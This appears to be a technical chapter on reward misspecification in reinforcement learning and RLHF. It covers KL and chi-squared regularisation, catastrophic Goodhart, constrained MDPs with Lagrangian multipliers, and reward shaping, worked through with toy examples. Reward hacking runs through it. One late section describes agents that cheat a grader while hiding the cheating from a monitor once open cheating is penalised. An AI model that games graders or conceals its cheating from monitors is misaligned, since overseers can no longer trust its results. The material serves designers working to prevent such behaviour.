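$$\sum_i p_i u_i+\alpha H(p)\;=\;\alpha\log Z\;-\;\alpha\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{p^*_i},\qquad p^*_i=\frac{e^{u_i/\alpha}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_j e^{u_j/\alpha}$$

The last sum is the KL divergence of p from p*, which is smallest only when the two are equal, so p* is the only optimum. This formula for p*, called the softmax, gives every option some probability, and the odds of one option against another depend only on the difference between their returns. In a problem with many states, the same formula applies in each state, with action values that count future entropy as well as future reward.

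With a unique optimum, ties no longer cause jumps. Xu proves that if two rewards differ by at most ε in every entry, then in every state the total variation distance between their regularised optimal policies is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

The proof first shows that the regularised action values change by at most ε/(1 − γ), by the same argument as for ordinary action values. It then shows that the softmax probabilities change by at most 1/(2α) times as much as the values. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, a reward change of ε = 0.001 shifts at most 5% of the probability in any state. With γ = 0.99, it could shift up to half.

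The theorem limits how much the policy can change in each state, but small changes can add up over time. For example, a 10% chance of leaving room B at each step nearly halved the time the cleaning robot spent there.

Xu writes that regularisation makes the agent give up some return and can make its behaviour less decisive. We can also bound the lost return. The regularised policy scores at least as high on the regularised objective as the proxy's optimal policy does, so its extra entropy bonus must make up for any proxy return it gives up. The loss is therefore at most α log n/(1 − γ) for n actions. For the courier, which makes one choice among five options, the bound is 0.16 at α = 0.1.

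### The courier's jump becomes a slope

B has a proxy return of 8 + 6w and C has a proxy return of 10, so the odds of choosing C over B are exp((2 − 6w)/α). At α = 0.1, the courier chooses C on 88% of mornings when w = 0.30 and on 10% when w = 0.37.

| w | True return, exact optimum | True return, α = 0.1 | True return, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14.00 | 13.66 |
| 0.37 | 14 | 13.60 | 12.24 |
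| 0.34 | 14 | 12.39 | 12.06 |
| 0.33 | 10 | 11.80 | 12.00 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 10.48 | 11.82 |
| 0 | 10 | 10.00 | 10.48 |

Cutting w from 0.34 to 0.33 now loses 0.59 instead of 4. But true return still changes by up to 6/α per unit of w, which is 60 at α = 0.1, so a designer who tests only w = 0.4 and w = 0.3 would see almost the whole drop. Raising α to 1 cuts the steepest slope to about 6, but the courier then loses 0.34 even when the proxy is exactly right.

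Randomness also spreads the loss to both sides of the old switching point. The regularised courier does better than the exact optimum below w = 1/3, because it still chooses B on some mornings, but does worse just above it. Each morning it still follows one policy or the other, so only its average behaviour changes gradually.

### Staying close to a reference policy

For a language model, maximum entropy means random tokens, so developers usually penalise distance from a model that already writes well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the proxy is a learned reward model, the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the model that training started with. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the standard formula for the optimum:

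$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

It follows from the same rearrangement as before. Entropy regularisation is the special case in which the reference policy chooses uniformly at random, and Xu's limit holds with β in place of α.

Suppose the courier's reference policy chooses C a thousand times less often than B. B and C are then equally likely when 2 − 6w = β log 1,000. At β = 0.1 this happens at w ≈ 0.22 instead of 0.33, and most of the change happens between w = 0.25 and w = 0.18. The penalty smooths the change and shifts it to a lower w, but the slope is as steep as before. If β is above about 0.29, C never becomes the more likely choice, even when the proxy gives care no weight.

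Protection grows only logarithmically as C becomes rarer. Making C another thousand times rarer moves the midpoint from 0.22 to 0.10. The reference policy also has to be good. If it chose C a thousand times more often than B, the change would come early, at w ≈ 0.45.

When responses earn the same reward, the KL penalty keeps them in the reference policy's proportions. Suppose a grader gives 1 for every right answer, and 80% of the reference model's right answers to some question have sound reasoning. Then 80% of the optimal policy's right answers to that question also have sound reasoning. Xu therefore describes the penalty as a tie-breaker.

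### When errors have heavy tails

If the penalty for favoring a rare response grows only logarithmically with its rarity, a large enough error in the proxy can outweigh it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward of a response into the true reward and an error, and studies how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in x, and light-tailed otherwise.

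Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, with a finite mean. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target average proxy reward and any positive limit on the KL divergence, some policy exceeds the target within the limit. To construct one, they take the responses with a proxy reward above some threshold t and raise their combined probability to c/t, for a fixed c. This adds at least about c to the average, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

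For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ and c is 10. Both policies in this table raise the average proxy reward by about 15.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding it, reference policy | Chance, new policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

If the reward had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would take a KL divergence of at least 112.

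If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero can't earn much more of it than the reference policy does. The gain in proxy reward then comes entirely from error, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Training achieves nothing in this case, though it doesn't necessarily do harm. The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think an agent with a fixed β would more likely let both the reward and the KL divergence grow.

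If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded, the true return rises without limit as β falls to zero. Because exp(r/β) splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error, independence means that the optimum favours high true reward as strongly as it would without any error.

Without independence, light tails aren't enough. In one of the paper's examples, true quality has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact except for mediocre responses, those within 1 of the average, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with lucky errors. (The paper says that their average quality tends to 0. It should tend to 1, because a response at the top of the mediocre range needs less luck, but either way it doesn't grow.)

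Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses written by a language model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked roughly normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous. They then searched for high-scoring text and found nothing dangerous. Using the best result 1% of the time would add about 0.02 to the average score, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

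These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for those two models on ordinary text, but they can't rule out a rarer exploit, which 16,000 samples could easily miss. Yet Gao and colleagues found that true reward does fall when training optimises a reward model too hard. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in that case depended on the true reward. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

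Designers can prevent the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward, but the cap can introduce a new misspecification. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Penalising occupancy instead of actions

The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities state by state, so it can miss small changes that add up. In an insulin-dosing example from *Correlated Proxies*, an agent whose proxy reward includes the cost of insulin gives slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy would. Its action probabilities stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true return.

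A penalty on the difference between occupancy measures accounts for the states the agent reaches. The researchers estimated this difference with a discriminator network and compared several penalties. The table shows the median true reward over five runs.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
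| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse. In the insulin task, nearly all the further improvement came from comparing occupancy instead of actions, and the best policy achieved 86% of the gain from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the χ² penalty on occupancy achieved only 11% of the corresponding gain.

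The results also make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because the researchers chose the strength of each one using the true reward, which designers usually can't do. Occupancy penalties aren't always better. A χ² penalty on states but not actions reached only −2.18 in traffic, barely better than the reference policy.

For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two kinds of penalty are the same. They differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because the agent's choices affect what it sees next.

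### Chi-squared penalties

The χ² divergence penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL does. If a policy does something a thousand times as often as the reference policy, each occurrence adds log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the KL divergence but 999 to χ². The first policy in the heavy-tail table has a KL divergence of 0.15, but its χ² is about 100,000.

Limiting the χ² divergence from the reference policy closes the loophole for heavy-tailed rewards with finite variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's average reward can't exceed the reference policy's by more than √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. A small χ² therefore limits the gain from error even when extreme errors are fairly common.

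Some developers combine the KL and χ² penalties. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) derives the optimum for a penalty equal to the KL divergence plus half the χ² divergence. At this optimum, if x is the ratio of an option's new probability to its reference probability, log x + x rises linearly with the option's reward. For large rewards, x grows roughly in proportion to the reward, while under KL alone it grows exponentially.

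We can compare the KL penalty with the combined penalty in the courier example, using β = 0.1 and only policies B and C. If the reference policy chooses B a thousand times as often as C and the proxy ignores care, the courier chooses C almost every morning under the KL penalty, but on only 1.8% of mornings under the combined penalty.

But the penalty discourages rare improvements as much as rare exploits. If B is the rare policy instead and the proxy is exactly right, the KL penalty alone lets the courier switch to B almost completely. With the combined penalty, the courier chooses B on only 3.7% of mornings, and its true return is 10.15 instead of 14.

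Evidence from language models slightly favours χ². In the RLHF task in *Correlated Proxies*, the reference model had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty increased it to 16.81 and training with the best χ² penalty increased it to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with KL. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also argues that KL alone doesn't make training robust enough, and cites work in which a mixed χ² penalty reduced over-optimisation.

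### Discounting uncertain rewards

A penalty for unusual behaviour treats all rare responses alike, including those the proxy scores correctly. Several methods from 2026 instead lower the reward only where the proxy seems unreliable.

Hahami and colleagues replace the single score for a response with a probability distribution over possible scores. They then imagine an adversary who can make this distribution worse but pays β for each unit of KL divergence. The lowest reward the adversary can achieve is

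$$\tilde r=-\beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If the possible scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals μ − σ²/(2β). For example, suppose several reward models agree on the courier's policy B, but their scores for C have a standard deviation of 0.5. At β = 0.1, C's proxy return drops by 1.25, which moves the tie with B from w = 0.33 to about 0.13.

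The normal formula can be badly wrong when the reward models split into two groups. Suppose eight of ten models score a response at 1 and the other two score it at −1, so the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| β | Exact discounted reward | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.6 |

In the last row, the normal formula gives a reward lower than any of the ten scores. The exact value approaches the mean when β is large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. Researchers already used the mean and the lowest score as rules of thumb for combining reward models, and the exact formula includes both as limits. But Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, and with only five models the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

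In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a penalty for unusual responses in best-of-N sampling. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A large prediction error on a new response probably means the response is unusual, so they subtracted a multiple of the error from its score. On school-level maths problems with 512 samples, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%.

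On a set of harder reasoning tasks, discounting the proxy reward raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response raised it to 22.1%, so the discount recovered only part of the accuracy lost by relying on the proxy.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) presents a method that lowers rewards where value estimates or human annotators disagree, and reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents. The tests used simple grids, simulated robots and simulated annotators. The method also assumes that disagreement accompanies error. If every reward model undervalues care by the same amount, the models all agree, and the courier still switches at w = 1/3.

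### Choosing the strength

For a KL penalty, the softmax formula gives a starting value. Suppose designers fear a behaviour whose proxy return could exceed that of the good behaviour by g, and which the reference policy chooses K times less often. To keep its odds against the good behaviour below o, they need

$$\beta\;\ge\;\frac{g}{\log(oK)}$$

C's advantage over B is at most 2, so when K = 1,000, keeping the odds at or below 1 in 100 requires a β of at least about 0.87.

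For a χ² penalty on occupancy, *Correlated Proxies* subtracts λ√χ² from the proxy return and sets λ to σ√(1 − r²). σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* instead derives √(1 − r²)/r for a proxy with a standard deviation of 1. At that standard deviation, the two values are close when r is 0.9 (0.44 and 0.48) but far apart when r is 0.2 (0.98 and 4.9). A designer with a poor proxy should probably start from the second formula, since the first never rises above 1 however weak the correlation.

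The second derivation also subtracts the square of the proxy gain from χ² before taking the square root, which gives a tighter guarantee. For the two checkpoints compared earlier, with r = 0.8, the guaranteed true gains rise from 0.75 and 0.5 to 0.92 and 0.54. In experiments, the resulting method had better worst-case returns than the one in *Correlated Proxies*. The new method optimises the worst case directly, so that comparison favours it, but it also had a higher average return over a wide range of correlations.

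These formulas depend on estimates, so designers should also train at several strengths and check the true reward on a sample. Yu and colleagues varied the weight of their discount from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (discount only).

| Weight of the discount | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
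| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

With a weight of 0.2, accuracy still falls by 7 points as N grows, so the discount is too weak. With a weight of 0.8, it falls by about 1 point. With a weight of 1, both columns are lower because the discount overrides useful information from the reward model.

During training, the clearest sign of a weak penalty is a proxy reward that keeps rising while accuracy on held-out problems falls. *ARMOR* (2026) describes this pattern in language models and notes that a policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring kinds of response despite a KL penalty. Designers should therefore also track how varied the responses are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists symptoms visible in the outputs, such as repetition, padding and an exaggerated style.

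If the KL penalty is too strong, the agent hardly improves on the reference policy. In the pandemic task, the KL penalty on actions had this problem, with a true reward of −12.20 compared with −12.26 for the reference policy. With too much entropy, the agent keeps choosing options it already estimates to be clearly worse.

The smoothing also depends on keeping β fixed. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, and this can bring the jump back. Suppose the reference policy chooses B and C equally often and the KL divergence may not exceed 0.3. The courier then chooses B on 87% of mornings when w is above 1/3 and on 13% when w is below it, so its true return drops by 2.9 at the switching point. Lowering α or β towards zero late in training has a similar effect, because a smaller penalty makes the slope steeper. Designers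 who do either should repeat their tests for sudden changes at the final setting.

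## How to choose between reward weights, constraints and small extra rewards

A regularisation term limits how much an agent harms a neglected goal, but it doesn't add that goal to the objective. Designers who know which goal their proxy neglects can give that goal a weight in the reward or require a minimum level of it. They can also add a small bonus that decides between behaviours the proxy scores almost equally.

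### What a weight can't select

Suppose the firm wants its courier to average a speed of 9 and a care score of 3. The courier can do this by following B on half its mornings and C on the rest, but no weight on care makes this mixture the only best choice. At w = 1/3 the mixture ties with B and C, and at any other weight either B or C scores higher. Tuning the weight by hand therefore can't reliably produce an average care score of 3.

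A constraint can produce the mixture. Suppose the courier must maximise speed while keeping its average care score at or above a threshold c.

| Required care c | Speed | True return | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 11 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 1/3 |
| 4.5 | 8.5 | 13 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 | 1/3 to 4/3 |
| 7.5 | 6 | 13.5 | 4/3 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | 4/3 or more |

As c rises from 0 to 6, the best policy moves along the edge from C to B, and true return is 10 + 2c/3. As c rises above 6, the best policy moves from B towards A, and true return falls.

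The last column comes from the Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint into part of the reward. The courier maximises speed + λ × (care − c), where the Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of care below the threshold c. Apart from a constant, this is the old proxy with λ in place of w. For every c between 0 and 6, the multiplier has to be 1/3, because the mixtures of B and C are optimal only at that value. The constraint therefore keeps the courier at the switching point, and c determines which of the tied policies is acceptable.

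If the true return is speed + care, B alone is the best policy, and any weight between 1/3 and 4/3 finds it. An error that keeps the weight in that range doesn't reduce the courier's return, but a weight just below 1/3 reduces it by 4. An error in the threshold always reduces the return, though a small error reduces it only a little. For example, c = 5 reduces it by 0.67. A weight is better for someone who knows roughly what care is worth, and a constraint is better for someone who knows how much care they need.

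The multiplier λ also helps the firm choose the threshold c, because it equals the speed lost per extra point of required care. Raising c increases true return as long as a point of care is worth more than λ. If the firm thinks a point of care is worth between 0.8 and 1.2 points of speed, it should stop at c = 6, where λ jumps from 1/3 to 4/3.

### How a constraint limits jumps

A constraint can be combined with a weight. If the courier maximises speed + w × care with c = 3, it still switches at w = 1/3, but from the mixture (9, 3) to B instead of from C to B. True return then changes by 2 instead of 4, and with c = 5 it changes by only 0.67.

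A constraint can also protect against growing ability. With w at 0.5, the courier that learned to drive recklessly (care score −5, speed t) switched to reckless driving at t = 13.5 and lost 5.5. If it instead maximises speed with care at 6 or above, it stays with B until t reaches about 22.7. It then starts mixing A with reckless driving, but at that point the mix has the same speed (8) and care score (6) as B, so the courier loses nothing by switching.

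The new mixture includes reckless driving on 3 mornings in 14, though, and the careful mornings offset these in the average. A firm that can't accept a single reckless morning needs a limit that applies to each morning separately.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

The general model is the constrained Markov decision process. It has one reward to maximise and one or more others with thresholds:

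$$\text{maximise } J_0(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_k(\pi)\ge\theta_k\ \text{ for } k=1,\dots,n$$

Here J₀ is the return from the main reward and each Jₖ is the return from a constrained one. (Many papers use costs with upper limits instead, which only changes the signs.)

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, gives a two-state example in which the best policy has to randomise. An agent starts on the left or on the right, and only its first action counts. On the left it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one. On the right it earns 1 on both. The constrained return must be at least 0. If the agent starts on the left three times in four, its options are:

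| What it does on the left | Main return | Constrained return |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves | 1 | −0.5 |
| Never moves | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Moves a third of the time | 0.5 | 0 |

The last policy earns twice as much as the only deterministic policy that respects the limit.

The optimal policy under constraints also depends on where the agent starts, which an optimal policy without constraints need not do. If the agent keeps moving a third of the time but starts on the left nine times in ten, its constrained return drops to −0.2. An agent that stays within its limits in training can therefore break them in use because it encounters difficult situations more often.

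Solving the constrained problem once and reusing the optimal multiplier as a fixed weight does not guarantee that the limit holds. In the example, the optimal multiplier is 1. With that weight, moving and staying both earn 0 on the left, so every policy ties, including the one that breaks the limit. The blog post's analogy is rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well, but only random play is safe if the opponent can respond. More generally, *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* states in its abstract that no fixed reward on states and actions can express this class of goals, which includes constrained problems.

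According to the blog post, randomising is hard to justify in products such as self-driving cars, where someone has to account for each decision. But checking whether there is a deterministic policy that meets a set of limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

Thresholds also cause jumps for a courier that can't mix. Its best choice is B when c is above 0 and at most 6, and A when c is above 6 and at most 9. A constraint can still make some policies optimal that no weight can. For example, the way of working with scores of (6, 7) becomes this courier's best choice when c is between 6 and 7.

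### Training with a multiplier

In practice, nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, so training adjusts it along with the policy. After each update of the policy,

$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(\theta_k-J_k(\pi))\big)$$

where η is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation, which rises while the agent breaks the limit and can fall once it is safely within it.

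Suppose the courier has to reach a care score of 3, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.01. The courier first follows C, which has a care score of 0, so λ rises by 0.03 per update. After 12 updates λ reaches 0.36 and the courier switches to B, which has a care score of 6. This is 3 above the threshold, so λ falls to 0.33 and the courier goes back to C. It then alternates between the two until training ends. A smaller η makes the swings in λ smaller, but the care score still swings between 0 and 6.

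The average over these updates is the right answer, (9, 3). The standard guarantee for this method covers only that average, not the final policy. A firm could store both versions of the courier and pick one at random each morning, but developers usually deploy only the last one.

In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several runs, but in a single run the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. Averaging the networks' parameters doesn't help, because the resulting network doesn't behave like an average of the policies.

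To fix this, they replace each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the simplest test case, one player chooses x to minimise xy and another chooses y to maximise it, and the solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, each ordinary update increases the distance from the solution by about 0.5%, which adds up to about 64% after 100 updates. The corrected updates spiral inwards. Both players need the correction, so correcting only the multiplier's updates doesn't guarantee convergence.

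Other researchers treat adjusting the multiplier as a control engineering problem. The update above responds only to the accumulated violation, so it reacts late and overshoots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a version that also responds to the current violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and reports less oscillation, so far only in simulated environments. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls oscillation "a broadly recognized challenge" even with a single multiplier. Its method uses a neural network to learn a separate multiplier for each state, which makes the oscillation worse unless something stabilises it.

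A KL penalty helps because it gives each multiplier a single best policy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this to reduce the constrained problem for a language model to a search for one number. If a courier's reference policy chooses B and C equally often and β = 0.1, a multiplier of 0.315 gives a care score of 1.5, 0.333 gives 3 and 0.352 gives 4.5. Every level of care now has its own multiplier, but the useful range of multipliers is narrow.

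In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out that the usual updates lack a guarantee for the final model even with this penalty. They prove that corrected updates converge if training can set every output probability directly. For a real network, they prove only that the final model ends up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

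### Tests on driving and maths problems

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) compared learned multipliers with fixed weights in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They took a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model already trained on driving examples and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The model had to avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area and keep to the right direction of travel, each in 99% of cases. The main reward covered progress, comfort and similar goals. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and a serious violation sets the score for a scene to zero.

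| Training | Ordinary scenes | Harder scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the driving examples | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Fixed weights tuned by hand | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Reward of zero after any violation | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Learned multipliers, their method | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Learned multipliers, older method | 0.737 | 0.536 |

With fixed weights, the model performed worse than before reinforcement learning. It made more progress along the route but left the drivable area more often. Giving no reward after any violation also worked badly, probably because a model that commits one violation then gets no credit for avoiding the others.

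Two hand-picked sets of weights can't show that no fixed weights would have worked. The learned multipliers also missed their targets on the test scenes. With the new method, the car stayed on the drivable area in 92.8% of ordinary scenes and 83.0% of harder ones, short of the 99% target.

In a second experiment, models solved school-level maths problems. The main reward favoured short answers, and correctness was one of the constraints. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model were:

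| Method | Average length (tokens) | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Combined rewards without learned multipliers (GDPO) | 127 | 76.8% |
| Learned multipliers, combined before normalising | 120 | 73.1% |
| Learned multipliers, combined after normalising | 257 | 88.7% |
| Learned multipliers, older method | 328 | 89.1% |

Without an effective constraint, the model saved tokens by giving more wrong answers. The second row shows that a multiplier offers no protection if the rest of the training system distorts its effect. Many systems divide rewards by their standard deviation among the responses to the same prompt. If developers add up the rewards before dividing, a signal that varies a tenth as much as the main reward has only a tenth of the influence its multiplier suggests. In the driving task, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area was almost at its maximum, but the car still missed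 that target.

Girgis and colleagues normalise the signals separately before combining them. This gives each multiplier its intended influence, but they acknowledge that it doesn't exactly preserve the original objective. The trade-off the model learns may therefore differ from the constrained optimum in the original units.

### How constraints fail

**The measured quantity can be a proxy.** Suppose the firm measures care by photographs of delivered parcels. The courier could handle parcels as in C but stop to photograph each one. This trick gives a speed of 9.5, a measured care score of 6 and a true care score of 0. With c = 6 it beats B, and true return falls from 14 to 9.5. A weight fails in the same way, because the trick scores 1.5 more than B at every w.

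The usual way of constraining a language model has this problem built in. Developers train a cost model on people's judgements of which of two responses is more harmful, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes, and then limit the cost model's score. The limit can therefore fail in every way that a learned reward can.

**The limit usually applies to an average.** Developers want to keep the cost of every response below a threshold, but that is hard to train, so many methods limit the expected cost instead. Nine responses with a cost of −1 then offset one with a cost of 9, even though that one may be the only response that matters.

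**The limit can be impossible to meet.** The courier's care score can never exceed 9, so if the firm requires 10, λ rises at every update without end. Girgis and colleagues scale their weights so that the multipliers and the main reward's weight add up to 1. Under that scheme, an impossible limit would drive the weight on speed towards zero. The courier would then have almost no reason to prefer A to guarding the parcels, which has the same care score, and its true return could fall from 13 to 9.

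Limits that the agent can only just meet also cause problems. At c = 9, every multiplier λ of 4/3 or more is optimal, so there is no single value for λ to converge to. Li and colleagues avoid this by assuming Slater's condition, which requires that some policy meets every limit with room to spare.

A designer can check whether a single limit is achievable by training an agent on the constrained quantity alone and seeing how high that quantity gets. With several limits, separate checks aren't enough. The courier can reach a speed of 9 or a care score of 5, but not both, because its highest speed at that level of care is 8.33. In a small problem, a linear programme can test all the limits together. In a large one, designers can start with loose limits and tighten them gradually, watching for a multiplier that keeps rising while the violation stays the same.

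### What a small bonus can do

Constraints need a measurement and a threshold. If the unwanted behaviour only ties with the wanted one, a small extra reward may be enough.

A tiny change in the reward broke the cleaning robot's tie at r = 0.9, and Xu suggests using such changes to favour the wanted action. For example, if a grader accepts both free text and a structured format, a tiny bonus for the structured format makes it the only best choice, and the model may switch to it abruptly.

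Without such a bonus, training may find a needlessly bad policy, as when the courier follows C at w = 1/3. Xu uses his test for rewards with a missing part to explain "clever slackers", models that answer correctly but ignore the user's other instructions.

That test covers only exact ties. At w = 0.3, B scores 0.2 less than C, so the test's conditions no longer hold, although the courier still loses 4. The bonus for B must now exceed 0.2 to have any effect, or 2 at w = 0.

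A tiny bonus also protects against only tiny errors in the weight. Adding 0.01 to B's return moves the switching point from w = 0.3333 to 0.3317, so the courier still leaves B if an error puts w below 0.3317. To keep the courier at B for every w above 0.25, the firm has to add 0.5. It makes more sense to base the bonus on the size of the likely error than to make it as small as possible.

The bonus must also stay below a certain size if it must never override the main reward. A bonus between 0 and b at each step can change the difference between two policies' returns by up to b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.001 per step can therefore outweigh a difference of up to 0.1 in the main return.

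Xu's main example of a successful tie-breaker is a method by Aggarwal and Welleck for controlling how long a language model reasons. The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.0003 for each token its output is above or below a target length given in the prompt. The trained models learned to match the target and answered more questions correctly than a comparison model with a hard token limit.

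This penalty does more than break ties, however. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, so the model gets a higher expected reward by stopping at the target even if another 1,000 tokens of reasoning would raise its chance of a correct answer from 50% to 75%. The experiment shows that a modest extra reward can control behaviour well, but not that a vanishingly small one can.

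### Patches that select the wrong policy

A small extra reward can select an unwanted policy as well as the wanted one. For example, a length penalty favours concise reasoning over padded reasoning when both lead to the right answer, but it favours a lucky guess with no reasoning over either.

Penalties can similarly move an agent from the best policy under the proxy to the second-best. Suppose honest code passes a grader 50% of the time, openly cheating passes 90% of the time, and cheating while hiding it from a monitor passes 88% of the time. A penalty of 0.5 whenever the monitor detects cheating lowers the return from open cheating to 0.4, so the best policy becomes hidden cheating. Something similar happened when researchers penalised signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning.

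Designers should therefore look for the next-best policy before adding a patch. One way is to train an agent with the known exploit blocked and see what it does instead. If it finds another exploit, the patch needs to cover what the two exploits have in common.

### Shaping that moves no switching point

Designers sometimes add rewards only to help an agent learn faster, and don't want them to change the best policy. Suppose the cleaning robot rarely finds its way from room B to room A, so they give it a bonus each time it does. A bonus of 0.2 shifts the point at which it abandons B from r = 0.9 to r = 0.92. With a bonus of 2.2, the best policy is to shuttle between the rooms forever without cleaning anything. Starting in B, shuttling earns 11.6, compared with 11.2 for moving once and then cleaning A.

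In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several well-known bugs of this kind to extra rewards that were not potential-based. Potential-based shaping, the safe form described earlier, adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. If Φ is 2 in room A and 0 in room B, the robot gains an extra 1.8 for entering A and loses 2 when it leaves. After one step of discounting, that loss is worth 1.8, so each round trip adds nothing. A robot that stays in A loses 0.2 per step, which cancels the bonus for entering if it never leaves. The shaping therefore leaves the switching point at r = 0.9.

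Other switching points also stay where they are, because shaping never changes the difference between two policies' returns. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that the only other change that is safe in general is multiplying the reward by a positive number. A different extra reward may be harmless in a particular environment, but proving this requires knowledge of that environment.

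When episodes end after a fixed number of steps, the last extra reward leaves a term that depends on the final state, so designers should set Φ to zero at the end of the episode.

Since shaping moves no switching point, it can't correct a misspecified proxy either, and it may help the agent find an exploit sooner.

### Which change to use

| Situation | Change to the objective | Check first |
|---|---|---|
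| The designer knows roughly what the neglected goal is worth | A weight | Whether the plausible weights cross a switching point |
| The designer knows how much of the goal is needed | A constraint | Whether the agent can meet it with room to spare, and whether an average is good enough |
| The plausible weights cross a switching point | A weight plus a constraint | How large a jump the constraint still allows |
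| The wanted behaviour ties or nearly ties with another | A small extra reward | The gap it has to overcome, and which other behaviours also earn it |
| The proxy is right but the agent learns slowly | Potential-based shaping | That Φ is zero at the end of an episode |
| The agent can fake the measurement of the goal | A better measurement before any of the above | What the agent does once the known trick no longer works |
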